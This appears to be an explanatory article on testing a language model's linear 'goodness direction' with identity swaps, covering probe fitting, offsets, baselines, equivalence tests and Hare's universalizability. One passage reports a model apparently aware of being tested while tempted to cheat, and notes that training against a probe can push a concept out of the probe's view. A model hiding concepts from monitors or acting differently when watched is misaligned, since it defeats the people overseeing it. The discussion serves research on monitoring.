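# Testing a language model's goodness direction by swapping names, gender, race and nationality

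## The goodness direction and the argument for swapping identities

A goodness direction is a line through a large language model's internal activity along which morally good scenarios should score high and bad ones low. Researchers find one by comparing the numbers a model computes while processing descriptions of good conduct with those it computes for bad conduct. An identity swap tests such a direction. The tester changes only the name, gender, race or nationality of a person in a scenario, then checks whether the score has changed. Nobody has to agree beforehand on how good or bad the scenario is. Whether the test works depends on an argument with three premises, each open to challenge.

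### From text to score

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes it through a stack of layers. At every layer, the network holds a list of numbers for each token, called the *hidden state* at that layer and position. OLMo-2 1B, a small open model from the research institute Ai2, has 16 layers, and each hidden state has 2,048 numbers. Training determines what the numbers represent, and their meaning isn't obvious from looking at them.

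We can treat the list as a point in a space with 2,048 axes. A *direction* in that space is an arrow, and we can measure how far any point lies along it, just as we can measure how far north a town is without knowing its longitude. Most work of this kind assumes that many concepts correspond to directions. A *linear probe* uses this assumption. It multiplies each number in the hidden state by a weight and adds up the results, and the list of weights defines a direction in the space.

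The simplest way to fit a goodness direction is to subtract one average from another. Suppose a researcher has a few hundred scenarios with the label "good" and as many with the label "bad". The researcher runs each one through the model and records the hidden state at a chosen layer, often at the last token, by which point the model has processed the whole text. The average for the good scenarios minus the average for the bad ones, rescaled to length one, is the goodness direction *w*:

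*w* = (average *h* of good scenarios − average *h* of bad scenarios) ÷ length of that difference

To score a new scenario *x*, the researcher takes its hidden state *h(x)* and projects it onto *w*:

score = *w* · *h(x)*

The dot means to multiply the matching entries and add the results. In a toy model whose hidden states have three numbers, the average might be (3, 1, 2) for good scenarios and (1, 1, 0) for bad ones. The difference is (2, 0, 2), which rescales to a *w* of about (0.71, 0, 0.71). A new scenario at (2, 4, 1) then scores about 2.1. If an edit to the text turned the 4 into a 1, the hidden state would change a lot but the score would stay the same, because *w* gives the second number no weight. Changing who a scenario is about can therefore change the hidden state without changing the score.

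*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) applies this recipe to 14 models, but contrasts one kind of moral concern with others instead of good with bad. A common alternative is to train a classifier to separate the two sets and use its weights as the direction. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) fits directions to the same sentences in both ways and compares them by their cosine, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for directions at right angles and −1 for opposites. The cosines averaged only 0.67 to 0.72. "The" goodness direction is therefore shorthand, since each direction is specific to a model, layer, set of scenarios and fitting method.

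Researchers have looked for such directions since at least 2022, when Schramowski and colleagues reported that earlier language models arranged moral judgments in ways that match human perceptions of right and wrong.

### Uses, and the trouble with labels

A goodness direction could serve as a monitor, running alongside a model and alerting a person whenever a plan scores low. *The Story So Far*, a plain-language guide to research on the insides of neural networks, describes a working example with a different concept. The AI company Anthropic was tempting its model Claude Mythos to cheat on tasks, and the model behaved suspiciously well. Researchers fitted a probe to detect whether the model was aware of being tested and ran it during the experiments. The probe indicated awareness between 8 and 17% of the time, which makes the good behaviour in those cases weaker evidence.

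A more ambitious use of *w* is as part of an AI system's objective. *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* proposes locating the system's internal concept of whatever people want it to aim at, locating the internal process that searches for plans, and pointing that process at the concept. If the aim is goodness, *w* is a candidate for the concept. *The pointer resolution problem* objects that a concept corresponding to what people care about may exist inside the system and still be very fuzzy. *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain like model based RL AGI* considers training a system to value human flourishing through the internal activity that represents it, and raises a related doubt about how anyone would know that the activity represents human flourishing and not a person saying the words "human flourishing".

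*The Story So Far* explains that if training penalises a network for activity along a probed direction but still rewards results that depend on the concept, the network tends to represent the concept somewhere the probe does not detect it. A flaw in an objective affects everything the system pursues, whereas a flawed monitor misses things or raises false alarms.

Both uses require some assurance that the direction is right. Researchers usually check a probe by holding back some labelled examples and counting how many it classifies correctly. This works for grammatical tense, but for goodness the count measures agreement with whoever wrote the labels, and people who write moral labels disagree. Xu and Sun (2026), in *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable*, give a standard example. A Kantian, who judges an act by the rule it follows, and a utilitarian, who judges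 it by the welfare it produces, may both refuse to deceive a friend, but they disagree when a lie would save a life. Moral views also differ between cultures. Xu, Rusnak and Kaplan (2026), in *Probing Ethical Framework Representations in Large Language Models*, acknowledge that ETHICS, the widely used set of labelled scenarios on which they trained their probes, carries Western cultural priors. If the labellers shared a prejudice, a direction that reproduced it would score well on their held-out examples.

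Some tests avoid this problem because they need no labels. The tester edits a scenario in a way that has a known effect on the right answer, even though the right answer itself is unknown. For example, rewording a scenario without changing its meaning leaves the correct verdict the same. Xu and colleagues ran this check after their main experiments, in which their probes on Llama-3.3-70B, a model from Meta, had reached 95% accuracy on scenarios about virtue and 84% on utilitarian ones. When they reworded test scenarios, the probes' predictions for the original and reworded versions correlated only weakly. They concluded that the probes relied partly on surface features of the templates behind the ETHICS scenarios, which accuracy on labelled examples had not revealed.

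Comparing two versions of one scenario has a further advantage. Reblitz-Richardson trained probes on short declarative sentences and then applied them to narrative dilemmas. The cut-off between "moral" and "neutral" often failed to carry over, because the whole scale of scores had slid. The ordering survived: in over 90% of pairs the moral text still scored above its neutral twin. A single score is therefore hard to interpret across different kinds of text, while a difference between two near-identical texts is much safer. For an original scenario *x* and its edited version *x′*, the difference is

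shift = *w* · *h(x′)* − *w* · *h(x)* = *w* · (*h(x′)* − *h(x)*)

so anything that adds the same amount to both scores drops out.

### The three premises

An identity swap is a label-free test in which the edit changes a person instead of a phrasing. Take a scenario in which a Canadian tourist finds a wallet on a train and keeps the cash. Change "Canadian" to "Brazilian" and score it again. People may dispute how bad the act is, but few would say that the answer depends on which of the two passports the tourist holds. In full, the argument runs:

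1. The goodness of an act does not depend on who, merely as such, is involved.
2. The swap changes only who is involved.
3. The direction measures goodness.
4. Therefore the score should not move.

The first two premises together imply that the act is exactly as good after the swap as before it. Adding the third implies that the number also stays the same. If the number changes, at least one premise is false for that scenario, but the change alone does not show which.

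Premise 1 is a claim in ethics. The words "merely as such" allow nationality to matter through something else, for instance when the scenario is about voting in a national election. Premise 2 is about language. A name or a label reaches the model as words, and words bring associations that the tester may not have intended. Premise 3 is about the model and the probe. The conclusion follows strictly only if this premise means that the score responds to goodness and nothing else. No fitted direction meets that standard, so we should expect the score to move somewhat even with a good one. "Should not move" can mean anything from exact equality to a change that is small compared with the difference between a good act and a bad one.

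### One direction or several

Premise 3 also assumes that the model contains something a single direction can measure. The evidence on this is mixed, partly because researchers have measured different things under similar names.

The August 2026 study by Reblitz-Richardson starts from Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological theory that moral judgment draws on several distinct concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and, in a later addition, liberty. The study used 40 moral sentences for each concern, paired each with a neutral sentence of similar length, structure and topic, and built a separate probe for each concern. The six probe directions would nearly coincide, with cosines close to 1, if the model had only a general detector of moral content, and would be at right angles, with cosines of 0, if it stored the concerns separately. The mean cosine between pairs was 0.26,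 compared with 0.013 for six non-moral probes built in the same way for properties such as tense, sentiment and grammaticality. This suggests that the moral directions are distinct but partly aligned, and that the alignment is not produced by the method.

It is less certain what the probes' common component represents. These probes separate moral text from neutral text, and a rescue and a betrayal both count as moral text. The component could therefore be moral relevance, which doesn't distinguish good from bad. It could also be emotional charge, since moral sentences tend to be more emotional than neutral ones. Reblitz-Richardson did not run the control that would distinguish the two. All three models also came from the same OLMo family.

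Xu and colleagues did use labels for right and wrong. They trained a probe on scenarios from one ethical framework and tested it on another, reasoning that probes would transfer evenly if the model had a single good-bad dimension. In Llama-3.3-70B, a probe for deontology, the ethics of duties and rules, classified 67% of virtue scenarios correctly. A probe for commonsense morality classified 51% of justice scenarios correctly, which is about chance. They took this to rule out a single dimension. Their own paraphrase result weakens the inference, because probes that partly detect one dataset's templates would also transfer badly to a dataset with different templates.

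*How Do LLMs Distinguish Normative Ethical Frameworks Internally?* supports an intermediate view. It covers 13 open models and six moral systems, and finds that the moral signal that affects the models' output lies in a shared "endorsement subspace", a small set of directions together with all their combinations. Each moral system has its own direction in this subspace, but in interventions on the hidden states, one system's direction can replace another's, with more success for some targets than for others. If this is right, a goodness direction is one of several in the subspace, and a defence built on it alone misses attacks that move along the others.

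Lu, Song and Wang (2025) make the strongest case for a single axis in *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*. They gave the model Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct 175 value statements to support or oppose and looked for the direction along which its hidden states varied most. At the layer they chose, this direction accounted for 26% of the variation and correlated at 0.89 with the model's final choice; no other direction came close. Shifting the hidden state along it raised or lowered the model's judgments, even in a separate task about the tone of news headlines. But the same axis also aligned almost perfectly with the model's verdicts on whether one letter comes before another in the alphabet, so it seems to track agreement in general, including moral approval. This is consistent with *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026),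 which reports that in 14 models the parts of the network behind moral answers also do non-moral work.

Xu and Sun show that a direction can easily be mislabeled. They built one vector by contrasting a Kantian instruction with a neutral one, and another by contrasting a utilitarian instruction with a neutral one. They then added each vector to the hidden states of three models while the models answered moral dilemmas. Asking for a framework in words increased its presence in the answers and reduced the other's. Adding either vector changed the presence of both frameworks in similar ways, and sometimes the two vectors produced identical answers. Only 5 to 8% of each vector, by squared length, was specific to its framework. Most of the rest matched a general request to apply some ethical framework.

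Their explanation applies directly to goodness directions. A vector captures whatever differs between the two sets of examples used to compute it, while its name reflects only what the researcher hopes it captures. Good and bad scenarios differ in goodness, but also in violence, mood and vocabulary, and they may differ in who appears in them. If one nationality appears more often in the bad examples, the subtraction can make *w* partly represent that nationality.

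In September 2026, Li, Teng and colleagues reported results that conflict with the simpler accounts in *Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models*. They used 251,334 crowd-sourced judgments of everyday behaviour to give each action a profile of ten numbers, one for the virtue and one for the vice in each of five moral foundations. They then used linear probes to predict these profiles from the hidden states of 23 models. R², the share of the variation in human judgments that a probe predicts, was 0.26 in the best model at its best layer. Care and harm were easiest to recover, at 0.34.

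This can be reconciled with the near-perfect accuracy of Reblitz-Richardson's probes, because telling a moral sentence from its neutral twin is far easier than predicting how typical a case of harm people would judge an act to be. Each record Li and colleagues used also came from a single annotator, so some of the unexplained variation may be noise in the human judgments. The results of Yu and colleagues fall between the two. In every base model they tested (a model not yet tuned to follow instructions), all five foundations were separable on real Reddit posts, but for the weakest the separation was not far above chance.

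Another measurement by Li and colleagues is more relevant to whether models have a line from bad to good. For pairs such as care and harm, they averaged the hidden states of the most typical cases of each and compared the two averages after removing what all the actions had in common. Opposite ends of a line would give a cosine near −1. Sanctity and degradation came close, at −0.75 on average, and were on opposite sides in all 23 models. But the cosine was positive for care and harm in 18 of the 23 models and for authority and subversion in 21, so in most models these supposed opposites lay on the same side of the centre. A researcher could still subtract the harm average from the care average in one of those models and use the result to score scenarios, because subtraction always gives a direction, whether or not the model has anything that runs from bad to good.

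## What it means for the direction to stay fixed

The goodness direction *w* is set before any names are swapped, and editing a scenario doesn't change its weights. A claim that the direction "stays fixed" under an identity swap must therefore refer to something other than the weights, and there are at least four possibilities. To distinguish them, suppose that every scenario has a good and a bad version (the tourist hands in the wallet, or keeps the cash), and that each version is written once with a person from group A and once with a person from group B.

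- *Same score.* Each scenario has the same score with B as with A.
- *Same gap.* The gap is the score of the good version minus the score of the bad one. It is as wide for B as for A, even if both scores have moved.
- *Same refitted direction.* A researcher who fits one direction on scenarios about A and another on scenarios about B obtains the same direction twice.
- *Same effect.* Adding *w* to the hidden state changes the model's answers by the same amount, whoever the scenario is about.

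If both versions keep their scores, the gap stays the same too. Otherwise, a direction can satisfy one of the claims while failing another. The three-premise argument leads to "same score", but some uses of a goodness direction need only "same gap".

### Why the hidden state has to move

Nobody should expect the whole hidden state to stay still. The model has read "Brazilian" where it previously read "Canadian", and without some trace of the difference it could not later answer a question about where the tourist comes from. The swap displaces the hidden state by a vector *δ* = *h(x′)* − *h(x)*, and only the part of *δ* that lies along *w* reaches the score:

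shift = *w* · *δ* = *L* cos *θ*

Here *L* is the length of *δ*, and *θ* is the angle between *δ* and *w*. The shift is zero when *θ* is 90 degrees, however large *L* is. Similarly, a model's decisions can stay the same while its hidden states change. Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, gave Google's Gemma-3-12B pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in racially associated names. Approval rates were equal, but the average hidden states for the two sets of names grew further apart through most of the network.

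The displacement can also differ between scenarios. If a swap added the same vector *u* to every hidden state, the score of every scenario that mentions the group would shift by *w* · *u*, which is called a *group offset*. If the displacement depends on what the person did, the gap between the good and bad versions' scores also changes by *w* · (*δ* for the good version − *δ* for the bad version).

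### An offset and a narrowed gap

Suppose that with identity A the good version scores +2.0 and the bad version −1.6, a gap of 3.6. The next two cases show what might happen with identity B.

In the offset case, B's versions score +1.7 and −1.9. Both have dropped by 0.3, so the gap is still 3.6. In the narrowed-gap case, they score +1.4 and −1.0. The good version has lost 0.6 and the bad version has gained 0.6, so the average shift is zero, but the gap has shrunk by a third to 2.4. A tester who reports only the average shift would miss the narrowed gap, and one who reports only the gap would miss the offset.

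Whether the offset or the narrowed gap does more harm depends on how the score is used. In the offset case, a monitor that raises an alarm whenever a score falls below −1.8 would miss the theft when A commits it (−1.6) but flag it when B does (−1.9). The offset is harmless in a system that chooses between two plans affecting the same person, because it adds the same amount to both plans' scores. The narrowed gap, however, can change the system's choice. Suppose the system adds the goodness score to a profit score, and the bad plan scores 3.0 higher on profit. The good plan then wins by 0.6 if the plans affect A, but loses by 0.6 if they affect B.

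Offsets can arise without any prejudice in the training data, because some ways of fitting a score leave them undetermined. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (Demir, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem for reward models, which score a language model's responses during training. A reward model usually learns from pairs of responses to the same prompt, and its training objective depends only on the difference between the two rewards. Adding a constant to every reward under one prompt doesn't change the objective, so rewards under different prompts need not share a scale. Similarly, fitting a goodness direction only on scenarios about A doesn't determine where B's scores should lie.

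Demir and colleagues also distinguish an offset, which changes the reward of every response to a prompt by the same amount, from a difference in how responses score relative to one another. The second is worse because a common training method standardises rewards within each prompt, which cancels only the offset. A reward model might, for instance, rate friendly answers higher for one group and terse lists higher for another. They found both differences in the reward model they used. It gave the same response a higher reward under white and male prompts, and the advantage was larger for responses that the language model had written for those prompts. To remove the difference in scale, they scored both sets of responses under one prompt, after rewriting the demographic words to match.

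### Measures from earlier swap tests

Researchers first developed most of these measures for text classifiers. *Perturbation Sensitivity Analysis to Detect Unintended Model Biases* (Prabhakaran, Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2019) took 1,000 comments from each of four online sources and replaced a pronoun in each comment with the names of controversial public figures. It then scored the results with a toxicity model (0 to 1) and a sentiment model (−1 to +1). The toxicity model gave "I hate Justin Timberlake" a score of 0.90 and "I hate Rihanna" a score of 0.69.

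The table applies the four measures they defined to the example above, treating A and B as two names and zero as the cut-off between "good" and "bad". It also shows the change in the gap.

| Measure | What it computes | Offset case | Narrowed-gap case |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScoreSens | Shift caused by a name, averaged over sentences | −0.3 | 0 |
| ScoreDev | Standard deviation of scores across names, averaged over sentences | 0.15 | 0.3 |
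| ScoreRange | Highest minus lowest score across names, averaged over sentences | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| LabelDist | Mismatch between the sets of sentences above the cut-off before and after the swap | 0 | 0 |
| Change in gap | Gap with B minus gap with A | 0 | −1.2 |

ScoreDev and ScoreRange detect both cases but don't distinguish between them. LabelDist depends entirely on the cut-off. None of the four metrics compares a good version with its bad twin. However, a tester who calculated ScoreSens separately for good and bad versions would get −0.6 and +0.6 in the narrowed-gap case and find the problem.

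In the actual experiment, the average ScoreRange was a little over 0.10 for toxicity and between 0.36 and 0.42 for sentiment. LabelDist for toxicity ran from 0.10 to 0.40, depending on the cut-off. Prabhakaran and colleagues also found that names shifted the toxicity score less in comments that were already very toxic (the size of the shift correlated at −0.48 with the sentence's original score). A pure group offset would have been the same size in every sentence, so at least part of what they measured was an interaction between the name and the rest of the sentence.

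A year later, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, built such swaps into CheckList, a general method for testing language software. Its *invariance test* edits an input in a way that shouldn't change the label and counts how often the prediction changes. When they swapped people's names in tweets to airlines, five sentiment models failed in 2.4 to 15.1% of cases. A case counted as a failure only if the predicted label changed and its probability moved by more than 0.1, an early example of a tolerance margin. With a cut-off at zero, the offset and the narrowed gap would both pass, since neither changes a label.

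CheckList also has a *directional expectation test*, in which an edit should move the output one way. Adding "You are lame" to a tweet, for example, should not make its sentiment more positive. Replacing a good act with a bad one is also such an edit, so swap testers can use the gap as a directional test for each group. Pelossi, Sevastjanova and colleagues (2026) trace today's demographic swap tests of language models to CheckList in *Exposing the Unsaid*.

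Direction-based studies often check only the sign of such a difference. *Echoes of Deeds* (2026) fits a moral direction by subtracting averages and counts how often a text with a positive moral history scores above its neutral counterpart. Comparing within pairs removes variation between items, but the count ignores the size of the difference, so a gap that shrank from 3.6 to 0.1 would still be a success.

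### Yardsticks for a shift

The units of a score are arbitrary because the typical length of a hidden state varies between models and layers. Dividing the shift by the gap makes it interpretable. In the offset case, −0.3 ÷ 3.6 is about −8%, so changing the person lowers the score by about a twelfth of the distance between handing in the wallet and keeping the cash.

Another common practice is to divide the average shift by its standard deviation across scenarios. The resulting statistic, *d*<sub>z</sub>, measures how consistent a shift is, so a tiny shift can have a large *d*<sub>z</sub>. In *Plausible but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) asked 37 language models to answer a 68-question workplace survey in the role of real Lithuanian employees, then changed one field of each employee's profile. The average size of *d*<sub>z</sub> for gender swaps was 0.17, but the answers moved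 by only 0.06 of the standard deviation among the human respondents. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest value for gender, 0.40, yet its answers moved by only 0.10 human standard deviations. The paper recommends reporting shifts in human standard deviations.

Even if the swap did nothing, *d*<sub>z</sub> would rarely be exactly zero, because models often pick their words partly at random and can answer the same prompt differently. In the same study, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė used 20 repeat runs on a panel of 30 employees to estimate this noise floor at about 0.09 for a sample of 100. This is close to the value expected by chance, since the average of 100 purely random shifts falls 0.08 standard deviations from zero on average. With 400 profiles, that distance would be 0.04. Seven of the 37 models stayed below the noise floor when gender changed.

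A *placebo swap* is a better baseline for a goodness score than repeat runs. It changes the wording but not the group, for example by replacing one name with another from the same group. Names differ in length, frequency and associations, and all of these can move the score. Running the model twice on the same text gives practically the same hidden state, so a baseline from repeat runs would be close to zero and almost any swap would exceed it. Tripathy and Buckmann used 15 Black-associated and 15 White-associated names, and compared the differences between races with those within each race. They concluded that differences between individual tokens did not explain the racial signal.

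The number of names matters as much as the number of scenarios. Suppose scores vary between names of the same group with a standard deviation of 0.25. A tester who uses one name per group should expect the two to differ by around 0.35 (0.25 × √2) even if the model ignores group membership. Adding a thousand scenarios with the same two names doesn't reduce this difference. With 15 names per group, the expected difference falls to 0.09, and a shift of −0.3 stands out.

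A further baseline is the shift along a random direction, which has no connection to goodness. If the swap moves the hidden state by a vector of length *L* in *d* dimensions, the shift is the projection of that vector onto the random direction. The squared entries of a unit vector add up to 1, so by symmetry each averages 1/*d*. The expected squared shift is therefore *L*²/*d*, and a typical shift is about *L*/√*d* in size. For *L* = 8 and *d* = 4,096, this is 8 ÷ 64 = 0.125. A shift of 0.3 is 2.4 times as large, and about 1.6% of random directions would give a shift of 0.3 or more in size.

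This baseline is easy to exceed, because hidden states vary much more along some directions than others, and a direction fitted to real text tends to line up with the high-variance ones. Reblitz-Richardson had a similar problem when testing whether the direction for a moral dilemma lies in the plane formed by the directions of the two conflicting concerns. A random direction would have about 0.1% of its squared length in that plane, and the dilemma directions had 11.8%. But they also had 4.4% in planes formed by unrelated moral concerns, so the share in the matching plane was less than three times what unrelated concerns gave. Swap testers can check for this problem by also projecting the displacement onto directions for tense or formality, fitted in the same way as *w*. If the name swap moves those scores as much as it moves the goodness score, the shift is weak evidence about goodness in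 particular.

### Refitting the direction for each group

To check for the "same refitted direction", the tester fits *w*<sub>A</sub> on scenarios about A and *w*<sub>B</sub> on scenarios about B, then takes their cosine. When the fit subtracts the average bad hidden state from the average good one, anything B's identity adds equally to both averages cancels, so a group offset doesn't affect *w*<sub>B</sub>. Rescaling the difference to length one discards its size, so the cosine would also be 1 in the narrowed-gap case, where B's good and bad versions only move closer together along the old line.

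The cosine does reveal a turn. Suppose the difference between good and bad is 3.6 units along *w* for A, and 3.6 units along *w* plus 3.6 units at right angles to it for B. The gap on *w* is the same for both groups, but the cosine between their refitted directions is only 0.71. The model here distinguishes good from bad conduct by B partly in a way that *w* does not measure.

A cosine below 1 does not by itself show that the direction has turned, since two samples of the same kind of text also give different directions. Said, Oguntade and colleagues (2026) measured the size of this difference in *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility*. They used 100 pairs of pleased and annoyed messages on 25 topics in each of three languages. They set aside ten topics for choosing a layer, then repeatedly split the other fifteen into halves and fitted a sentiment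 direction to each half. Across four models, the average cosine between halves was 0.74 to 0.87 in English, 0.59 to 0.76 in Hausa and 0.10 to 0.40 in Yoruba. A cosine of 0.8 between two groups would therefore be unremarkable for an English sample of this size.

This check is needed even when accuracy is high, because two probes can each work for their own group while their directions are poorly determined. For one Gemma model on Yoruba, the directions from the two halves agreed at only 0.10, but a classifier at the same layer still identified the sentiment correctly 62.5% of the time.

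Said and colleagues also give a formula for the cosine to expect between two full samples if the underlying directions were identical. With *r*<sub>A</sub> and *r*<sub>B</sub> as the cosines between halves within each group, it is

expected cosine = √(*g*(*r*<sub>A</sub>) × *g*(*r*<sub>B</sub>)), where *g*(*r*) = 2*r* ÷ (1 + *r*)

The function *g* corrects for the halves being smaller than the full samples. If the cosine between halves is 0.8 for A and 0.7 for B, the expected cosine between A and B is 0.86. The formula assumes that the sampling errors in the two directions are independent, which may not be true. In a comparison of Hausa and Yoruba texts with the same texts translated into English and back, all fifteen cosines exceeded the expected value.

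This problem is extreme for identity swaps because A's and B's scenarios are the same texts with different names, so any oddity in the sample shifts both directions the same way and raises the cosine. One remedy is to fit *w*<sub>A</sub> on half of the scenarios and *w*<sub>B</sub> on the other half, keeping all scenarios on a topic in the same half. The tester then compares the cosine between *w*<sub>A</sub> and *w*<sub>B</sub> with the cosine between two directions for A, one fitted on each half. If the cosine between A and B is lower over many such splits, the person's identity has changed the direction.

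Reblitz-Richardson retrained each probe on random resamples of its 32 training pairs and counted a direction as stable if the retrained directions had an average cosine above 0.8 with the original. This check is more lenient than comparing separate halves, because the resamples share many sentences with the original set. A stable direction can also represent the wrong thing. In one Yoruba test, Said and colleagues found a layer where the agreement between halves was 0.94, but the direction there was almost identical to one that separated long messages from short ones.

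A direction is an average over many pairs, so it may fit some of them poorly. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) measures this by taking the cosine between each pair's difference vector and the average vector. Averaging these cosines separately for groups A and B would show whether *w* describes the good–bad difference equally well for both groups' scenarios.

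### Adding the direction to the hidden state

The claims so far concern what a researcher can read from the hidden state, while "same effect" concerns how the model uses it. The researcher replaces *h* with *h* + *αw*, where *α* sets the strength of the push, and runs the rest of the network. If *F* maps the hidden state to the model's answer, the effect of the push is *F*(*h* + *αw*) − *F*(*h*). Because *F* is not linear, this effect can depend on everything else in *h*, including the person's identity, so the same push can have different effects on two scenarios with equal scores.

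Yu and colleagues found that pushing hidden states along their moral directions predictably changed the models' moral behaviour, so such tests are feasible. But a score does not always track the model's answer. Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models*, gave four models the records of 768 patients and stated whether missing a case of diabetes or raising a false alarm would be worse. All four models had a direction representing which error was worse, but a patient's movement along it tracked the change in the model's answer only in the two larger models.

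Testers could adapt a design by Tripathy and Buckmann. They averaged the difference in hidden states between applications with Black-associated and White-associated names, added multiples of this vector to individual applications, and counted how many decisions flipped, separately for initial approvals and initial denials. In Gemma-3, pushing towards the Black-associated average was much more effective than pushing the other way, and in Qwen2.5 the asymmetry was reversed. If the models had treated the two directions of change alike, pushing White-associated approvals one way would have flipped about as many decisions as pushing Black-associated approvals the other way. The vector represents race, so the result is not direct evidence about a goodness direction. To test one, a researcher would add *w* to scenarios about A and B and compare the changes in the answers.

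The comparison needs a suitable scale, because equal pushes look unequal in percentages if A and B start from different probabilities. A push that raises a 50% chance of approval to 73% raises a 95% chance to only 98%, though it adds the same amount to the log-odds, the quantity that the model's output layer works with. Tripathy and Buckmann recorded the difference between the model's raw values for "approve" and "deny" alongside the decisions, and a test of *w* could use the same quantity.

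### Evidence that nothing changed

Swap studies often find "no significant difference", but this doesn't show that the score stayed the same. As Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026) explain in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, there may be no meaningful difference, or the sample may have been too small or too variable to detect one. No experiment can show that a difference is exactly zero, but an *equivalence test* can test whether any difference is too small to matter. Equivalence tests have long been used in drug trials, and Lakens (2017), *Equivalence Tests*, is a widely used primer on them.

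The tester first sets a margin, the largest shift that would count as negligible. The tester then runs two one-sided tests, one to rule out a true shift above the upper limit and one to rule out a true shift below the lower limit. If both tests reject at the 5% level, the scores count as equivalent. This is the same as checking whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely inside the margin.

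For example, suppose the margin is 10% of the gap, or ±0.36, and shifts vary between scenarios with a standard deviation of 1.2. A test with 20 scenarios finds an average shift of −0.3. The 95% interval runs from −0.86 to +0.26 and includes zero, so the shift is not significant. But the 90% interval, from −0.76 to +0.16, extends well outside the margin. The test has established neither a difference nor equivalence. If a test with 2,000 scenarios finds the same average and spread, its 90% interval runs from −0.34 to −0.26. The shift is now highly significant, but the whole interval is inside the margin, so the tester can report a real but negligible offset.

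The gap needs its own margin because the narrowed-gap case has an average shift of zero and would pass a test on shifts alone. This margin is convenient to express as a ratio. Tomek and colleagues note that drug regulators treat two products as equivalent when the confidence interval for the ratio of their measurements lies between 0.80 and 1.25. The ratio for the narrowed gap is 2.4 ÷ 3.6 = 0.67, which would fail even that generous standard.

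No statistical rule determines the margin. One reasonable approach is to make it small compared with a difference that clearly matters. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) uses 5 percentage points because the gap between its tiers of models is 30 to 48 points, and repeats the analysis with margins of 3 and 7. Setting the margin as a share of the good–bad gap follows the same logic. For a monitor, the distance between typical scores and the alarm threshold is more relevant, because a shift of 5% of the good–bad gap matters a great deal if many scenarios lie just above the threshold.

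Narrow margins require a lot of data. *DETECT-3B-Omni is Agnostic of Content and Demographics* (2026) tests whether a detection model is equally accurate across speakers' gender, age and region, with a margin of ±2 percentage points and 99% intervals. Even if 2,560 recordings were split in half at random, the interval for the difference in accuracy could be wider than that margin. In the wallet example, fitting the interval inside ±0.36 would take about 32 scenarios even if the average shift were exactly zero.

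A tester can also report the smallest margin that the data support instead of choosing one. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) does this because, with more than 11,000 paired trials, effects too small to matter would be statistically significant. For the test with 2,000 scenarios, the smallest supported margin is about 0.34, or 9.6% of the gap, and readers can decide whether that is acceptable.

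These tests all measure averages, but the three-premise argument applies to each scenario separately. If a swap raised the score by 1.0 in half of the scenarios and lowered it by 1.0 in the other half, the average shift would be zero, and with enough data the swap would pass the test at any margin. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) reports a similar pattern in question answering, where irrelevant context left overall accuracy looking stable but flipped answers to individual questions. To check that the flips were not just noise, the study split its repeated trials into random halves and correlated the question-by-question changes between them. The correlation averaged 0.73 on one benchmark, so the same questions were affected each time. A swap tester can run a similar check by calculating each scenario's shift with one half of the names and again with the other half. If the two sets of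 shifts correlate strongly, the swap consistently changes the scores of particular scenarios, even when the average shift is zero.

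## When a change of identity should leave a moral judgment unchanged

Premise 1 of the argument for identity swaps is that who is involved in an act does not in itself affect how good the act is. Moral philosophers have defended several such principles. The least controversial covers a change of name but not a change of gender, race or nationality, so most identity swaps rest on a stronger moral assumption.

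### Universalizability

That least controversial principle is *universalizability*, and the British philosopher R. M. Hare (1919–2002) gave the best-known account of it. Hare held that anyone who makes a moral judgment about one case must make the same judgment about every case with the same universal properties, meaning properties we can describe without referring to a particular individual. If Ana was wrong to keep the cash from a lost wallet, Ben would be wrong to keep it in a situation exactly like Ana's. Anyone who condemns Ana and excuses Ben has to point to some difference between the cases other than the fact that one person is Ana and the other is Ben.

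Hare's reason, as Lemasters explains in *Hare on Universalizability*, was that things are good or bad because of their other properties. It therefore makes no sense to say that two acts are alike in every other respect but only one is good. For this reason, Hare regarded a breach of universalizability as a logical mistake, not a moral failing.

This takes care of bare names. A name picks out a person without describing them, so if a swap turns "Ana" into "Ben" and changes nothing else about the case, the verdict has to stay the same. (Real names also hint at gender, class and age, which is a problem for premise 2.)

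Gender and race differ from names because they are universal properties. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare* credits Hare with separating two ideas that philosophers had often confused. A principle is *universal* if it refers to no individuals, and *general* if it covers a wide class of people or acts. "Always give true evidence on oath" is less general than "Always tell the truth", but just as universal. "Women who keep lost wallets act worse than men who do" is also universal, because it names nobody, and a sexist could apply it consistently. Hare accepted this limit, writing that "no moral judgement or principle of substance follows from the thesis alone".

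Nationality is a borderline case. "Brazilian" describes millions of people, but it refers to one particular country, so a strict follower of Hare could reject a principle about Brazilians. This objection matters little, because a defender can often restate the principle without naming a country, for example as "people ought to help their compatriots first".

Hare added a test of reversed roles to argue against principles like the sexist one. Suppose A owes money to B, B owes money to C, and the law lets creditors put debtors in prison. If B thinks "I ought to put A in prison", B must also accept that C ought to put B in prison, and few people in B's position will accept that. The test works even if B has no debts, since B can imagine having them. Similarly, a man who judges women more harshly must accept that he should be judged more harshly if he were a woman.

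But some people would accept it. Hare called them fanatics, people so attached to an ideal that they would apply it against their own interests. In *Moral Thinking* (1981), he tried to answer the fanatic by arguing that anyone who judges morally must give equal weight to the preferences of everyone affected, so the fanatic's ideal counts only as one preference among many. The argument leads to a form of utilitarianism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that many critics found it implausible that using the word "ought" could commit a speaker to so much. If they are right, we need a moral premise as well as logic to rule out a consistent racist's view.

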